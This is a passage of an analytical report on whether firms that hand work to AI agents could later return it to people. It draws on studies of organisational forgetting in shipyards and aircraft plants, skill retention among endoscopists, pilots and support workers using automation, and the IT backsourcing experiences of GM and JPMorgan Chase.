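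In the same model, forgetting played a smaller role in the L-1011's costs but still contributed to them. That result is less certain because the researchers had no parts records from Lockheed and had to use a substitute measure. Benkard had tested for the effects of a strike and found little, but had no measure of parts shortages. For Lockheed, a forgetting rate of 4% a month is probably closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

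Kleiner and colleagues also found that costs rose slightly just before and after each of three strikes at the two companies, then soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had taken the strikers' places on the line, so people who knew how to build the planes kept building them. The researchers attribute the small increase to individual workers getting rusty.

These strikes are much stronger evidence against very fast forgetting than against Benkard's estimate. Lockheed's 1977 strike lasted three months. At a loss of 4% a month, K would fall by about 12% in that time, even with no production. On Benkard's steep learning curve, that would add only 8% to the hours per plane, which might well count as a slight increase. At the monthly loss of 25% that Argote and colleagues found in shipyards, hours would rise by almost a third, even on an ordinary 20% curve.

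Strikers also return to their old jobs, whereas laid-off workers often don't. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about the kind of loss Benkard had in mind. They do suggest that a factory can lose most of its workforce for a few months and recover quickly, provided the managers can do the work and the workers come back.

### A two-year stop

Suppose that a firm stops doing a task for 24 months and then resumes. On a curve where doubling K cuts hours by 20%, the formula gives these results:

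| Knowledge lost per month | Half-life of K | K left after 12 months | K left after 24 months | Hours per unit after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 100% | 100% | unchanged |
| 4% | 17 months | 61% | 38% | 1.4 times as many |
| 5% | 13.5 months | 54% | 29% | 1.5 times as many |
| 15% | 4.3 months | 14% | 2% | 3.5 times as many |
| 25% | 2.4 months | 3% | 0.1% | 9 times as many |

At a loss of 5% a month, a firm that once needed 100 people would need about 150 at first, which is expensive but manageable. At 25%, it would need about 900. Both rates are equal or close to estimates from serious attempts to measure forgetting. Until someone settles the rate, the formula is almost no help in working out whether a firm could afford to return to human work.

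The ninefold figure cannot be right, though. A firm that has forgotten everything should be no slower than a beginner, and even Lockheed's first L-1011 took only about six times as many hours as its best. At the Liberty yards, a ship in December 1941 took about 2.2 times as much labour as one three years later. Suppose a firm makes ten units a month and loses 25% of its knowledge monthly, so that its K has levelled off at 40. After 13 months without production, K is back to 1, where it was when the firm made its first unit, and each unit takes 3.3 times as many hours as before the stop. If the stop lasts longer, the formula gives more hours per unit than the firm needed for its first, and the error grows with the length of the stop.

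There is also little reason to expect a constant rate during a long stop. Benkard justifies the constant by supposing, for example, that a company loses the same fraction of its staff every month. That is plausible for a working factory, but a firm that closes a department loses most of the department's people in a week, so few remain to leave later. None of the estimates comes from a plant that stood idle for two years. Restarting a line after the experts have left can also involve lost recipes or suppliers that no longer exist, which no value of λ describes.

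The forgetting rate and the learning curve should also come from the same study. Benkard estimated the 4% monthly forgetting rate together with a much steeper learning curve, on which doubling K cuts hours by about 35%. With both of Benkard's figures, a two-year stop would raise hours by about 85%, compared with 37% in the table. The two estimates are linked because the faster knowledge fades, the more it must reduce hours while it lasts to explain how far hours fell.

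Within those limits, the formula can also give a rough estimate of the recovery. If a firm that loses 5% a month stops for two years and then returns immediately to its old output, it will need about 30% more labour over the first year than it did before the stop. At the end of that year, each unit will still take about 17% more hours. These extra hours are part of the restoration cost. They do not include the work of finding and hiring people, because the formula assumes the workers are available.

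### Pizza shops, architects and car parts

Building ships and planes is physical work, and knowledge might fade at quite a different rate in an office. The evidence from services is mixed. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) followed 36 pizza stores in south-western Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The cost of making a pizza fell as each store gained experience, but that knowledge faded rapidly, even though the stores stayed open.

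Benkard gives a λ of 0.75 to 0.85 for the shipyard and pizza studies and treats it as monthly. But Darr and colleagues used weekly data in the pizza study. If their λ is also weekly, a store would lose half its knowledge or more within a month.

*Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* (Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks, 2008) examined seven years of project records from an architectural engineering firm and found, by contrast, that the firm forgot virtually nothing. The firm also learned from experience, and learned faster as its experience grew.

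Benkard offers an untested hypothesis to explain the difference. Ships, aircraft and franchises, the three industries in which researchers had found forgetting by then, all depended on labour and on what individual workers learned, and all had high turnover. Engineers may stay longer than pizza cooks, and their drawings and calculations remain on file when they leave. Data from a single engineering firm cannot confirm the hypothesis. The engineers also kept doing the work for all seven years, so the study is encouraging for a firm that keeps its people in practice, but it doesn't show how much know-how the firm would have retained if software had designed its buildings.

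*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (2015) reports slower losses across 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains that came from experience alone and 13% of the gains from deliberate projects. At 16% a year, a gain would shrink by half in about four years. These losses are in quality rather than K, so they do not fit directly into the formula, but they are far slower than Argote and colleagues' shipyard estimate.

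How much the suppliers lost also depended on the kind of knowledge and where they kept it. Improvements to the production process faded, while improvements to quality assurance did not. Knowledge built into technology lasted better than knowledge held in routines or people, so a supplier has reason to turn a lesson into a machine setting. A firm that wants to return from AI agents to human work benefits from this only if it still has technology that people can use. The hypothetical motor insurer that cancelled its old case-handling screens discarded what may have been its most durable knowledge.

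Most of these studies cannot separate the loss of people from the loss of skill among those who stay. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) designed a method to separate the two and applied it to ambulance companies and their staff. They found that the companies forgot and that fading skills accounted for a sizeable part of the forgetting, which fits the accounting firm's experience.

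### When output continues without people

Unlike a closed shipyard, a firm that uses AI agents never stops producing, and the formula defines q as whatever the organization produces. Suppose the insurer's agents settle nearly all of its 1,200 claims a day. If q includes those claims, K keeps rising, and the formula predicts that a return to human handlers will get easier the longer they stay away from the work. The formula is useful for estimating execution capacity only if q is limited to the claims that people settle.

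If people settle 24 claims a day, or 2% of the total, the insurer's human K will eventually fall to 2% of its former level. On a 20% curve, each claim would then take 3.5 times as long. But the one or two handlers who settle those claims are in full practice and will not slow down that much. The estimate makes more sense for the dozens of new people the insurer would have to hire. Because K is a single total for the whole firm, it can be the same for a small team of experts and a large team that is out of practice.

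The task may also change while people are away from it. Most Liberty ships followed one design, and Lockheed made few changes to its production process once it was running, because managers in the industry believed that any disruption would reduce productivity. By contrast, an insurer's AI agents might be using new forms, suppliers and rules within a year. A claims handler who remembered everything about the old process would still have a lot to learn, and none of the estimated rates include this loss.

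But unlike a closed shipyard, the insurer still has customers, working relationships with garages and a daily supply of finished claims that new handlers could learn from. Until they retire, managers who used to settle claims could also step in, as the aircraft supervisors did.

The shipyard and aircraft studies also measure only labor hours, so they could miss a failure like the accounting firm's forgotten step. Skipping a step saves time, so the accountants might have looked more productive by this measure. An insurer that brings handlers back should therefore check their settlements as well as their speed.

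## Endoscopists, airline pilots and support agents: what individuals can still do without the machine

Researchers cannot use shipyard records to isolate the skills of the workers who stay. To measure those skills, they have to watch people work with the machine switched off. They have done this with doctors who look for growths in the bowel, airline pilots, and human customer support agents who answer questions by chat. The results range from a marked decline to a lasting improvement.

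### Four clinics in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Detection software is advisory AI because it marks suspicious spots on the live video and leaves the rest to the doctor.

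*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided colonoscopies at four Polish clinics in the three months before AI software arrived and roughly the three months after. The clinics installed the software in late 2021 for a randomized trial. It switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

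Forgetting is a poor explanation for this, although Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* presents it as a sign of how quickly AI can erode ability. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and never stopped working unaided. They did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, about a fifth fewer than in the first, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

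If the drop is real, the endoscopists were probably looking less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who get used to help become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using the software. A lapse of attention can harm patients as much as a lost skill, but it may be much easier to correct.

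The drop may instead have happened because the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. Counting those done with and without AI, diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and the additional patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

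The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance. But similar software raised detection by about eight percentage points across 20 randomized trials, so one would expect a rate well above 28.4% if the patients were similar. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation that also fits the Polish data. They suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided group had already got worse through using it on other days.

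The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, where the difference could be due to chance. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 points, but an unusually high rate tends to drop back towards the average anyway. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

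In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors with reliable software shift their effort from spotting growths to other tasks, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the software fails or misleads them. They recommended regular sessions with the AI off, and separate audits of work done with and without it. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study only to generate hypotheses.

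### Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, counts the Polish study as the only direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill by using AI. At least two other studies had by then tested endoscopists without their software, and neither found a loss of skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori, a researcher at the University of Oslo, worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 mm or more:

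| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. Individually, six doctors declined, five improved and two stayed the same.

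The trial cannot rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm. The Polish doctors kept finding advanced adenomas as often as before, so any growths they missed may have been mostly small ones, which the Norwegian count would have excluded.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so the decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be good news for an organization considering a return to work without AI, but nobody has yet followed the same doctors through a decline and a recovery.

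A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023 at a hospital that put the software in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors there also used AI for some patients and not for others. Detection without the software did not decline in those three years, and doctors who had started with high rates improved.

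But the study took place at a single hospital, and according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the research team included developers of the software. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The two groups of patients may also have differed in some way that the researchers' matching missed. Neither explanation implies that the doctors had lost the ability to work unaided.

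### Sixteen pilots in a jumbo-jet simulator

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls and its flight management computer follows the route, so they are more like AI agents than the endoscopists' software, which only advises. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator without these systems. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flight hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer.

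The researchers distinguished hand-eye skill from mental skill. Hand-eye skill is reading the instruments and moving the controls to hold a course, altitude and speed. Mental skill is knowing where the aircraft is, working out what has to happen next and noticing when an instrument is wrong.

The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills. All 16 had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, turned off. With both off during the arrival, the pilots still stayed on course in 47 of 48 attempts. They kept within 10 knots of the assigned speed in 41 of the 48, compared with 44 when the autopilot flew.

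Partial automation also caused problems. After an abandoned landing, the pilots strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand but kept the flight director and the automatic throttle, compared with only two when they did everything themselves. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle behaves without the autopilot. A firm that takes work back from agents but keeps some of the automation could have similar problems, because its staff would rarely have worked with that combination.

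The pilots did much worse at the mental work. They had to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had once learned to do and none still practised. Fifteen could tune in a beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Four never set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after giving up the landing. These pilots had the right information in front of them but failed to consult it at the right moment, because for years a computer had kept track of what came next.

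The researchers also disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made three instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed something odd but often did not investigate. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 remarked on it, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots did so at least four times. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work."

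Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they "set it and forget it." That may be right, but the correlation comes from 16 people on a single day, and it could also arise because some pilots have always concentrated better than others.

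A larger limitation of the experiment is that nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and it had no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. The errors therefore show what the pilots could not do in 2014, but not how much their skills had declined. Their assistant in the cockpit had also been told not to point out mistakes, whereas a real co-pilot would have.

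### What regulators require

Aviation is one of the few industries in which the law requires people to stay in practice. Casner and colleagues describe the US rules for individual pilots as they stood in 2014. After almost two years without flying, a pilot could still fly without passengers in conditions good enough to navigate by sight, but could not fly by instruments after six months of inactivity. The shorter limit reflects research such as a 1971 experiment that trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and retested them. The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills but lost their memory for procedures.

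Since March 2019, US regulations have also required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly departures and arrivals by hand, fly slowly by hand, and cope with unreliable airspeed readings. For ordinary flights, the Federal Aviation Administration relies on advice. Its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path encourages airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually when conditions allow.

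These requirements cover one of the failures the 747 pilots handled badly. They may do less to improve pilots' general ability to work out what has gone wrong. In the simulator, pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues think airlines may have pilots rehearse the same few failures over and over, which would teach them to recognize those failures and little else.

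### Support workers when the AI went down

The most encouraging evidence comes from customer support at a software company. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) examined data on 5,172 support workers, some of whom received an AI tool that read their customer chats and suggested replies. Workers could edit or ignore the suggestions, and followed them about 35% of the time. With the tool, they solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least skilled and least experienced solved about 30% more.

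During outages, when the tool gave no suggestions, the workers still did better than they had before they started using it, so they appear to have learned from its advice.

Part of that improvement might have come from ordinary experience. New workers who never had the tool went from solving about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5 within eight to ten months. But workers kept more of their gains if they had used the tool for longer, and especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. That pattern is harder to attribute to experience, although those who followed the suggestions closely may also have been more eager to learn.

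People do not always learn from the advice a machine gives them. In the investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues, people who received forecasts learned little from them, and in another short experiment, programmers who used an AI assistant did worse on a quiz about their own work. The content of the advice may explain why support agents learn more from suggested replies. A forecast gives an answer without the method behind it, whereas a suggested reply is a complete example of how a good support worker would handle the problem. Someone who has sent a hundred such replies can write the next one without help.

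Skilled workers had less to gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the quality of the best workers' chats fell slightly when they had the tool, perhaps because it distracted them or because accepting a suggestion was easier than thinking of a reply. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomized experiment at the Chinese online marketplace Alibaba, found that customer ratings rose most for the support workers who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest. Both declines happened while the AI was available, so neither is evidence that workers lost skill. The Alibaba study leaves that question to later research.

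None of this applies to a company whose AI answers customers by itself. The support workers handled every conversation themselves, even when an outage cut off the AI's suggestions.

### How fast unused skills fade and return

In 1998, Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 studies of skill decay in people who had stopped doing a task altogether. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put an average person below roughly nine in ten of the same group at the end of their training. Physical tasks held up better than mental ones, and tasks that depend on speed held up better than those that depend on accuracy, which agrees with what Casner and colleagues saw in the simulator.

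Much of that research tested people who had learned a task in a course or a laboratory, so it probably overstates how much someone with 20 years in a job would lose in a year away. Mental skills do not always fade quickly. According to the title of a 2011 anaesthesia study, people retained a complex procedure for at least a year after a single simulator session, although Casner and colleagues cite the study as evidence that mental skills do fade quickly.

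Relearning is usually quicker than learning for the first time. In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of meaningless syllables and measured how much less time he needed to relearn them, which he called "savings". He needed about a third less time after a day and about a fifth less after a month. Nonsense syllables are nearly the worst case, because they connect to nothing else a person knows. A claims handler who has forgotten the details of a policy still understands insurance, and should save considerably more than a fifth of the original learning time.

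The shipyard formula doesn't account for savings in relearning. It treats lost knowledge as if the organization had never had it, so regaining it takes as much production as acquiring it did. If experienced staff relearn faster than beginners learn, the formula overestimates the recovery time for a firm that kept its people or can rehire them. It may be about right for new recruits, who have no earlier learning to build on.

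### Why the results differ

| People | What the machine did | Their practice without it | Performance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists (Budzyń and colleagues) | Marked possible growths | About half of examinations | Lower detection rate, cause disputed |
| Norwegian endoscopists (Pedersen and colleagues) | Marked possible growths | Came before and after a phase with AI | No significant change |
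| Japanese endoscopists (Okumura and colleagues) | Marked possible growths | About half of examinations | No decline in three years |
| Pilots, controlling the aircraft (Casner and colleagues) | Moved the controls | Occasional for most, rare without any aids | Mostly intact |
| Pilots, navigating (Casner and colleagues) | Followed the route | None by radio beacon | 15 of 16 made a significant error |
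| Support workers (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Suggested replies | Handled every chat, with suggestions | Better than before they had AI |

The clearest failure occurred where a machine had taken over the task and people had stopped practising it. People who only received advice did well without it, apart from the Polish doctors, whose case is doubtful. These studies cannot show whether people kept their skills because the AI only advised them or because they kept practising, since every advisory tool in the table left them doing the work. If practice is the reason, a person who approves an AI's advice all day without working through the problem is in much the same position as the pilots.

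Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because the pilots hardly ever flew without all their aids and could still do it. The type of skill seems to matter too. This is discouraging for offices, where nearly all the work is mental. A claims handler has to remember what a file still needs and notice when an estimate doesn't fit the accident, which is more like navigating by beacon than holding a steady course. The pilots went wrong with a correct chart in front of them, so an insurer's handlers could miss steps even if its manuals are up to date.

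Experience probably protected the pilots. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines reduce early training in manual flying, because the pilots they tested had mastered flying by hand before they relied on automation. Bainbridge had the same concern about later generations of plant operators. But beginners gained the most from advisory AI, both in Norway and in customer support. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who first trained with AI had better results later, though the study included only six doctors. Beginners may therefore do well with AI if they still do the work themselves, but may learn nothing if it does the work for them.

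A lost skill may turn out not to matter, as with copying by hand. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they no longer need to, because they can treat many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, and the old skill may still matter for complications that require open surgery.

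## General Motors and JPMorgan Chase: bringing outsourced IT work back in-house

When a company outsources a task, its own staff stop practising it but the supplier's staff carry on, so the company can try to hire them if it later wants the work back. Two very large companies did this with their information technology (IT). General Motors (GM) began in 2012, after decades of relying on suppliers, and the change took several years. The bank JPMorgan Chase moved about 4,000 people to IBM in 2003 and began taking about as many back in January 2005. Researchers call bringing outsourced work back in-house "backsourcing".

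### General Motors

GM bought Electronic Data Systems, an IT services company, in 1984. According to Gardner Business Media's *GM Aims to Absorb Most of Its IT Work*, GM kept it as a supplier after spinning it off in 1996 and after Hewlett-Packard bought it in 2008. By 2012, only about 1,500 of the 10,000 people who worked on GM's IT were GM employees. GM's managers usually described the work as 90% outsourced, slightly above the share of outside workers (about 85%).

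The change came after a crucial GM computer broke down in 2011. *General Motors wants to be the '$150 billion startup'* (Levin, 2013) reports that the chief executive, Dan Akerson, was appalled by the failure and shocked at how much responsibility outside vendors had. In February 2012 Akerson hired Randy Mott, who had helped run IT at Walmart and Dell before moving to HP. Five months later, Mott announced that GM would do most of its IT work itself.

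In October 2012 GM and HP agreed that 3,000 HP employees who already worked on GM's systems would join GM within six months (NDTV, *GM to shift 3,000 Hewlett-Packard workers to its payroll*). By June 2013 GM had 5,900 IT employees, more than 2,500 of them from HP, Mott told Levin (2013) in *For GM, software is a savior*. GM had roughly quadrupled its IT staff in under a year, and more than half of the new employees came from HP.

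GM found most of its later recruits outside HP. It employed 10,000 IT workers by 2015, according to *GM lays off 325 workers in closure of Georgia tech center* (Ballentine, 2025). HP had fewer than 500 people left to send under the agreement, so the transfer accounts for only about a third of the growth in GM's IT workforce over three years. GM opened four software centres near universities and hired both graduates and experienced staff. The last to open was in Chandler, Arizona, when the other three were already running, according to General Motors' *GM Officially Opens Information Technology Center in Phoenix Area* (2014). About a quarter of the first 500 people at Chandler were recent graduates.

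Mott said he had been surprised by how easy it was to find and keep good people, given the talk of a national shortage. His comment comes from a company press release, reprinted as Automotive World's *GM*, where a manager is unlikely to complain about recruits, but the growth in staff supports it. GM was hiring people with skills that thousands of other employers also used. It was also taking work away from suppliers. CBS News' *New GM CIO Plans IT Hiring Binge In Detroit, Warren* predicted that those suppliers would cut jobs as a result, which would have put more experienced people on the market.

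GM hired staff faster than it got the new organization working well. *IT Push to Speed Product Development, GM's Akerson Says* (Zoia, 2013) reports a prediction by Mott, who was in charge of the in-house operation, that it would need about five years to reach full capacity, with most of the benefit arriving within three. In August 2014, two years after the announcement, Mott estimated that GM was more than halfway to goals such as doubling the speed at which it delivered projects.

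The cost of bringing the work in-house is hard to separate from the cost of GM's other changes. Zoia reports that GM invested more than half a billion dollars in facilities. Outside estimates put GM's IT spending at $3 billion to $4.5 billion a year, so the facilities cost roughly a ninth to a sixth of one year's budget. But GM was also replacing 23 data centres with two, which it might have done even if suppliers had kept the work. The half billion also excludes recruitment, training and any problems while thousands of people settled in. GM called its new contract with HP, which covered the transfer, "cost-neutral" but did not disclose its value.

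Akerson told Zoia that GM wasted $1 billion to $2.5 billion a year on IT and hoped to eliminate the waste. The upper figure would be more than half of GM's IT spending, even by the highest outside estimate of that spending. These were hopes from the first year, and some of the savings would have come from simplification and automation, such as an online tool that replaced the people who reset passwords.

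GM planned to scrap at least 40% of its software applications and build new ones, rather than recreate the department it had before 1984. Its recruits therefore did not have to learn every quirk of the old systems. A company that moves work back from AI agents to people could do the same. The hypothetical motor insurer, for instance, might find it easier to design a new claims process for people than to reconstruct the one its sixty handlers used to follow.

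GM has since cut much of the staff it built up. In 2023 it closed the Chandler centre and eliminated 940 jobs (Newsday, *General Motors to close information technology center near Phoenix*, 2023). In October 2025 it laid off about 325 people and announced the closure of its centre in Georgia. In May 2026 it began cutting another 500 to 600 IT jobs. Bloomberg's *GM to Cut Hundreds of White Collar Workers in IT Overhaul* (2026) attributes that round partly to cost, while The Next Web's *GM is firing 600 IT workers and hiring AI engineers* says the aim was to swap skills, not to save money. The Next Web also reports that the cut covered more than 10% of the IT department. If so, the department had fewer than 6,000 people beforehand, although GM does not publish the number and may no longer count the same jobs as in 2015.

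GM made the cuts eight to eleven years after it had 10,000 IT workers, so they are weak evidence of whether bringing IT work back in-house succeeded. They do make the value of that move harder to estimate, because GM paid to build a larger staff than it later wanted.

### JPMorgan Chase

In December 2002, JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract for IBM to run the bank's data centres, help desks, distributed computing and networks. The trade publication DQ Channels reported that about 4,000 JPMorgan employees and contractors would move to IBM in the first half of 2003.

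The arrangement lasted less than two years. In July 2004 the bank merged with Bank One, which had cancelled an outsourcing contract of its own in 2002. On 15 September, JPMorgan Chase and IBM announced that the work would return to the bank (JPMorgan Chase, 2004). About 4,000 IBM employees and contractors would transfer to the bank from January 2005. By then, the people who had moved to IBM in 2003 would have been away for 18 months to two years.

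About 4,000 employees moved to IBM and about 4,000 moved back, and most of the original staff probably did return, but not all of them. Bank Systems & Technology's *JPMorgan Chase Cancels Outsourcing Deal With IBM* wrote that the bank was rehiring "the same 4,000 employees", and the bank later told the magazine Baseline that it had brought back just about all of them. But according to CIO's *Backsourcing Pain*, which is based partly on interviews with current and former staff, IBM told some of the transferred employees that their jobs would probably be gone within a year or two, and some of them left as soon as they could. IBM also cut the pay of most of the consultants on the account and eventually let many of them go. The joint announcement of the return covered only the people "currently supporting" the bank, who could have included replacements.

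Several advantages let the bank bring the work back quickly. Charles Costa, the executive in charge of its technology infrastructure, said in *Bringing It Home* (McDougall, 2004) that it was early in the contract and many employees had not changed location or function. A network engineer could move to IBM and back and still look after the same network. The bank also wrote down every process IBM carried out for it so that it could repeat them in-house, and held meetings to tell returning staff what they would be doing.

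The merger also helped because Bank One had just opened a $150 million data centre and had managers who were used to running IT themselves. Its head of IT, Austin Adams, took over the merged bank's IT. He had already taken operations back from outsourcers six times at earlier companies, according to eWeek's *JPMorgan Reclaims IT*. Few companies planning to bring IT back in-house could find anyone with that much experience.

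JPMorgan Chase said it wanted to make full use of what Bank One had built. Channel Insider's *Why JP Morgan Chase Really Dropped IBM* (2005) argues that the real reason was the bank's overspending, since it spent more than twice as much on technology per employee as its competitors. In either case, IBM had not failed as a supplier and could keep the systems running until the handover. An insurer that had to switch off its agents after a run of wrong payments might not have months for a handover.

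Employees told CIO that some IT projects slowed down and some daily tasks did not get done, which left a backlog of requests. Morale and productivity suffered, and managers spent years preparing for one reorganization and then the other. David Rosario, a network engineer, moved to IBM and back, then found his post on a list of 12 that JPMorgan Chase planned to eliminate because Bank One's staff did the same work. He had already found another job in the bank. A spokesperson said the staff "simply changed employers, not jobs" and denied that there had been any struggle.

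Both accounts can be true, since people who keep their jobs don't need retraining but may still put off a project if they don't know who will employ them next year. Some of the disruption also came from the original outsourcing or the merger, and CIO's interviews are not enough to separate it from the disruption caused by bringing the work back in-house.

About a year later, the bank told Baseline that its computing was as efficient as it had been under IBM. It had completed 500 system conversions in the past year, including one, begun by IBM, that moved 94 million credit card accounts to a single system. The bank was saving the 15% to 20% margin it had paid on hardware and software bought through IBM. Adams said it was too early to estimate the total savings.

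But the bank probably had to pay IBM for ending the contract early. The bank would not comment, but William Bierce, a lawyer who negotiates such contracts, told McDougall that tens of millions of dollars would be a conservative estimate. One of his former clients had paid $60 million to leave a much smaller contract. Such a fee has little to do with lost skill, and a firm that pays for agents by the month might not owe one.

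### How typical these returns are

Leyh et al. (2018) reviewed research on backsourcing in information systems and found that such studies were still scarce, despite decades of research on outsourcing. There is no reliable figure for the share of outsourced IT work that companies take back. Ralph Schonenbach, who ran an outsourcing consultancy, told CIO that backsourcing can be so disruptive that "most people don't do it". He had a commercial interest in the subject, and Adams's six earlier moves to bring IT work back in-house suggest that it was almost routine for some managers.

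Costs vary just as widely. Farmers Group, an American insurer, paid $4 million in fees and penalties to leave one contract, a fraction of what Bierce's client paid. CIO reports that companies routinely spend more on IT after bringing it back in-house than they paid the supplier, at least in the short term. If that is right, GM's expectation that its costs would not rise was unusually optimistic. The report does not separate the one-off cost of retraining from the continuing cost of salaries, either of which could raise spending in the first year.

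Surveys have mostly examined why companies decide to bring outsourced work back. In a survey of firms in the United States and Britain, those less satisfied with work they had sent abroad were more inclined to bring it back. A survey of 251 experts on IT outsourcing found that the supplier's service quality had no clear effect on the decision, but that high switching costs discouraged companies from bringing work back. The two surveys asked about different kinds of outsourcing, which may explain why their findings on satisfaction differ.

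The result on switching costs matters more here, because it implies that the known cases of backsourcing are a biased sample. A company that expects bringing work back in-house to be ruinous will put up with its supplier, so it won't appear in the case studies. GM had the money to hire thousands of people, and JPMorgan Chase could draw on Bank One, with which it had merged. Their experience therefore probably makes backsourcing look easier than it would be for the average company.

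Companies that outsource are often advised to keep some experts of their own, both to supervise the supplier and to make a return possible. The two cases fit this advice but don't test it, since there is no similar company without experts to compare them with. Akerson complained to Zoia that suppliers had not always given GM the attention it needed, and concluded, "We have to have a core competency in IT." At JPMorgan Chase, people who already ran their own systems took charge of the return. GM, however, had kept only about 1,500 IT employees and hired someone from outside to lead its return. A company that has kept too few experts can apparently hire more, as long as other organizations have been employing them.

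### Why agents are different

Suppose the motor insurer had outsourced its claims to a contractor instead of handing them to AI agents, and 52 of its handlers had moved to the contractor. The insurer's own execution capacity would have fallen just as far, because it would have kept only eight handlers either way. But five years later, the contractor would still employ about fifty people who settled claims every day, including some who had never worked for the insurer. If the insurer wanted the work back, it could offer them jobs.

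If agents had done the work for those five years, there would be no such group to hire. The former handlers might have changed careers or retired. The insurer would have to find them, persuade them to come back and wait while they relearned the work, or else train beginners.

A human supplier preserves individual skills, procedures that people can follow, and software with screens that people can read, because its staff need them to do the work. It also has to train beginners to replace staff who leave. JPMorgan Chase could copy IBM's processes because IBM's staff were carrying them out. The depreciation rates that economists estimated for shipyards and aircraft factories don't apply to this outsourced work, because people never stopped doing it.

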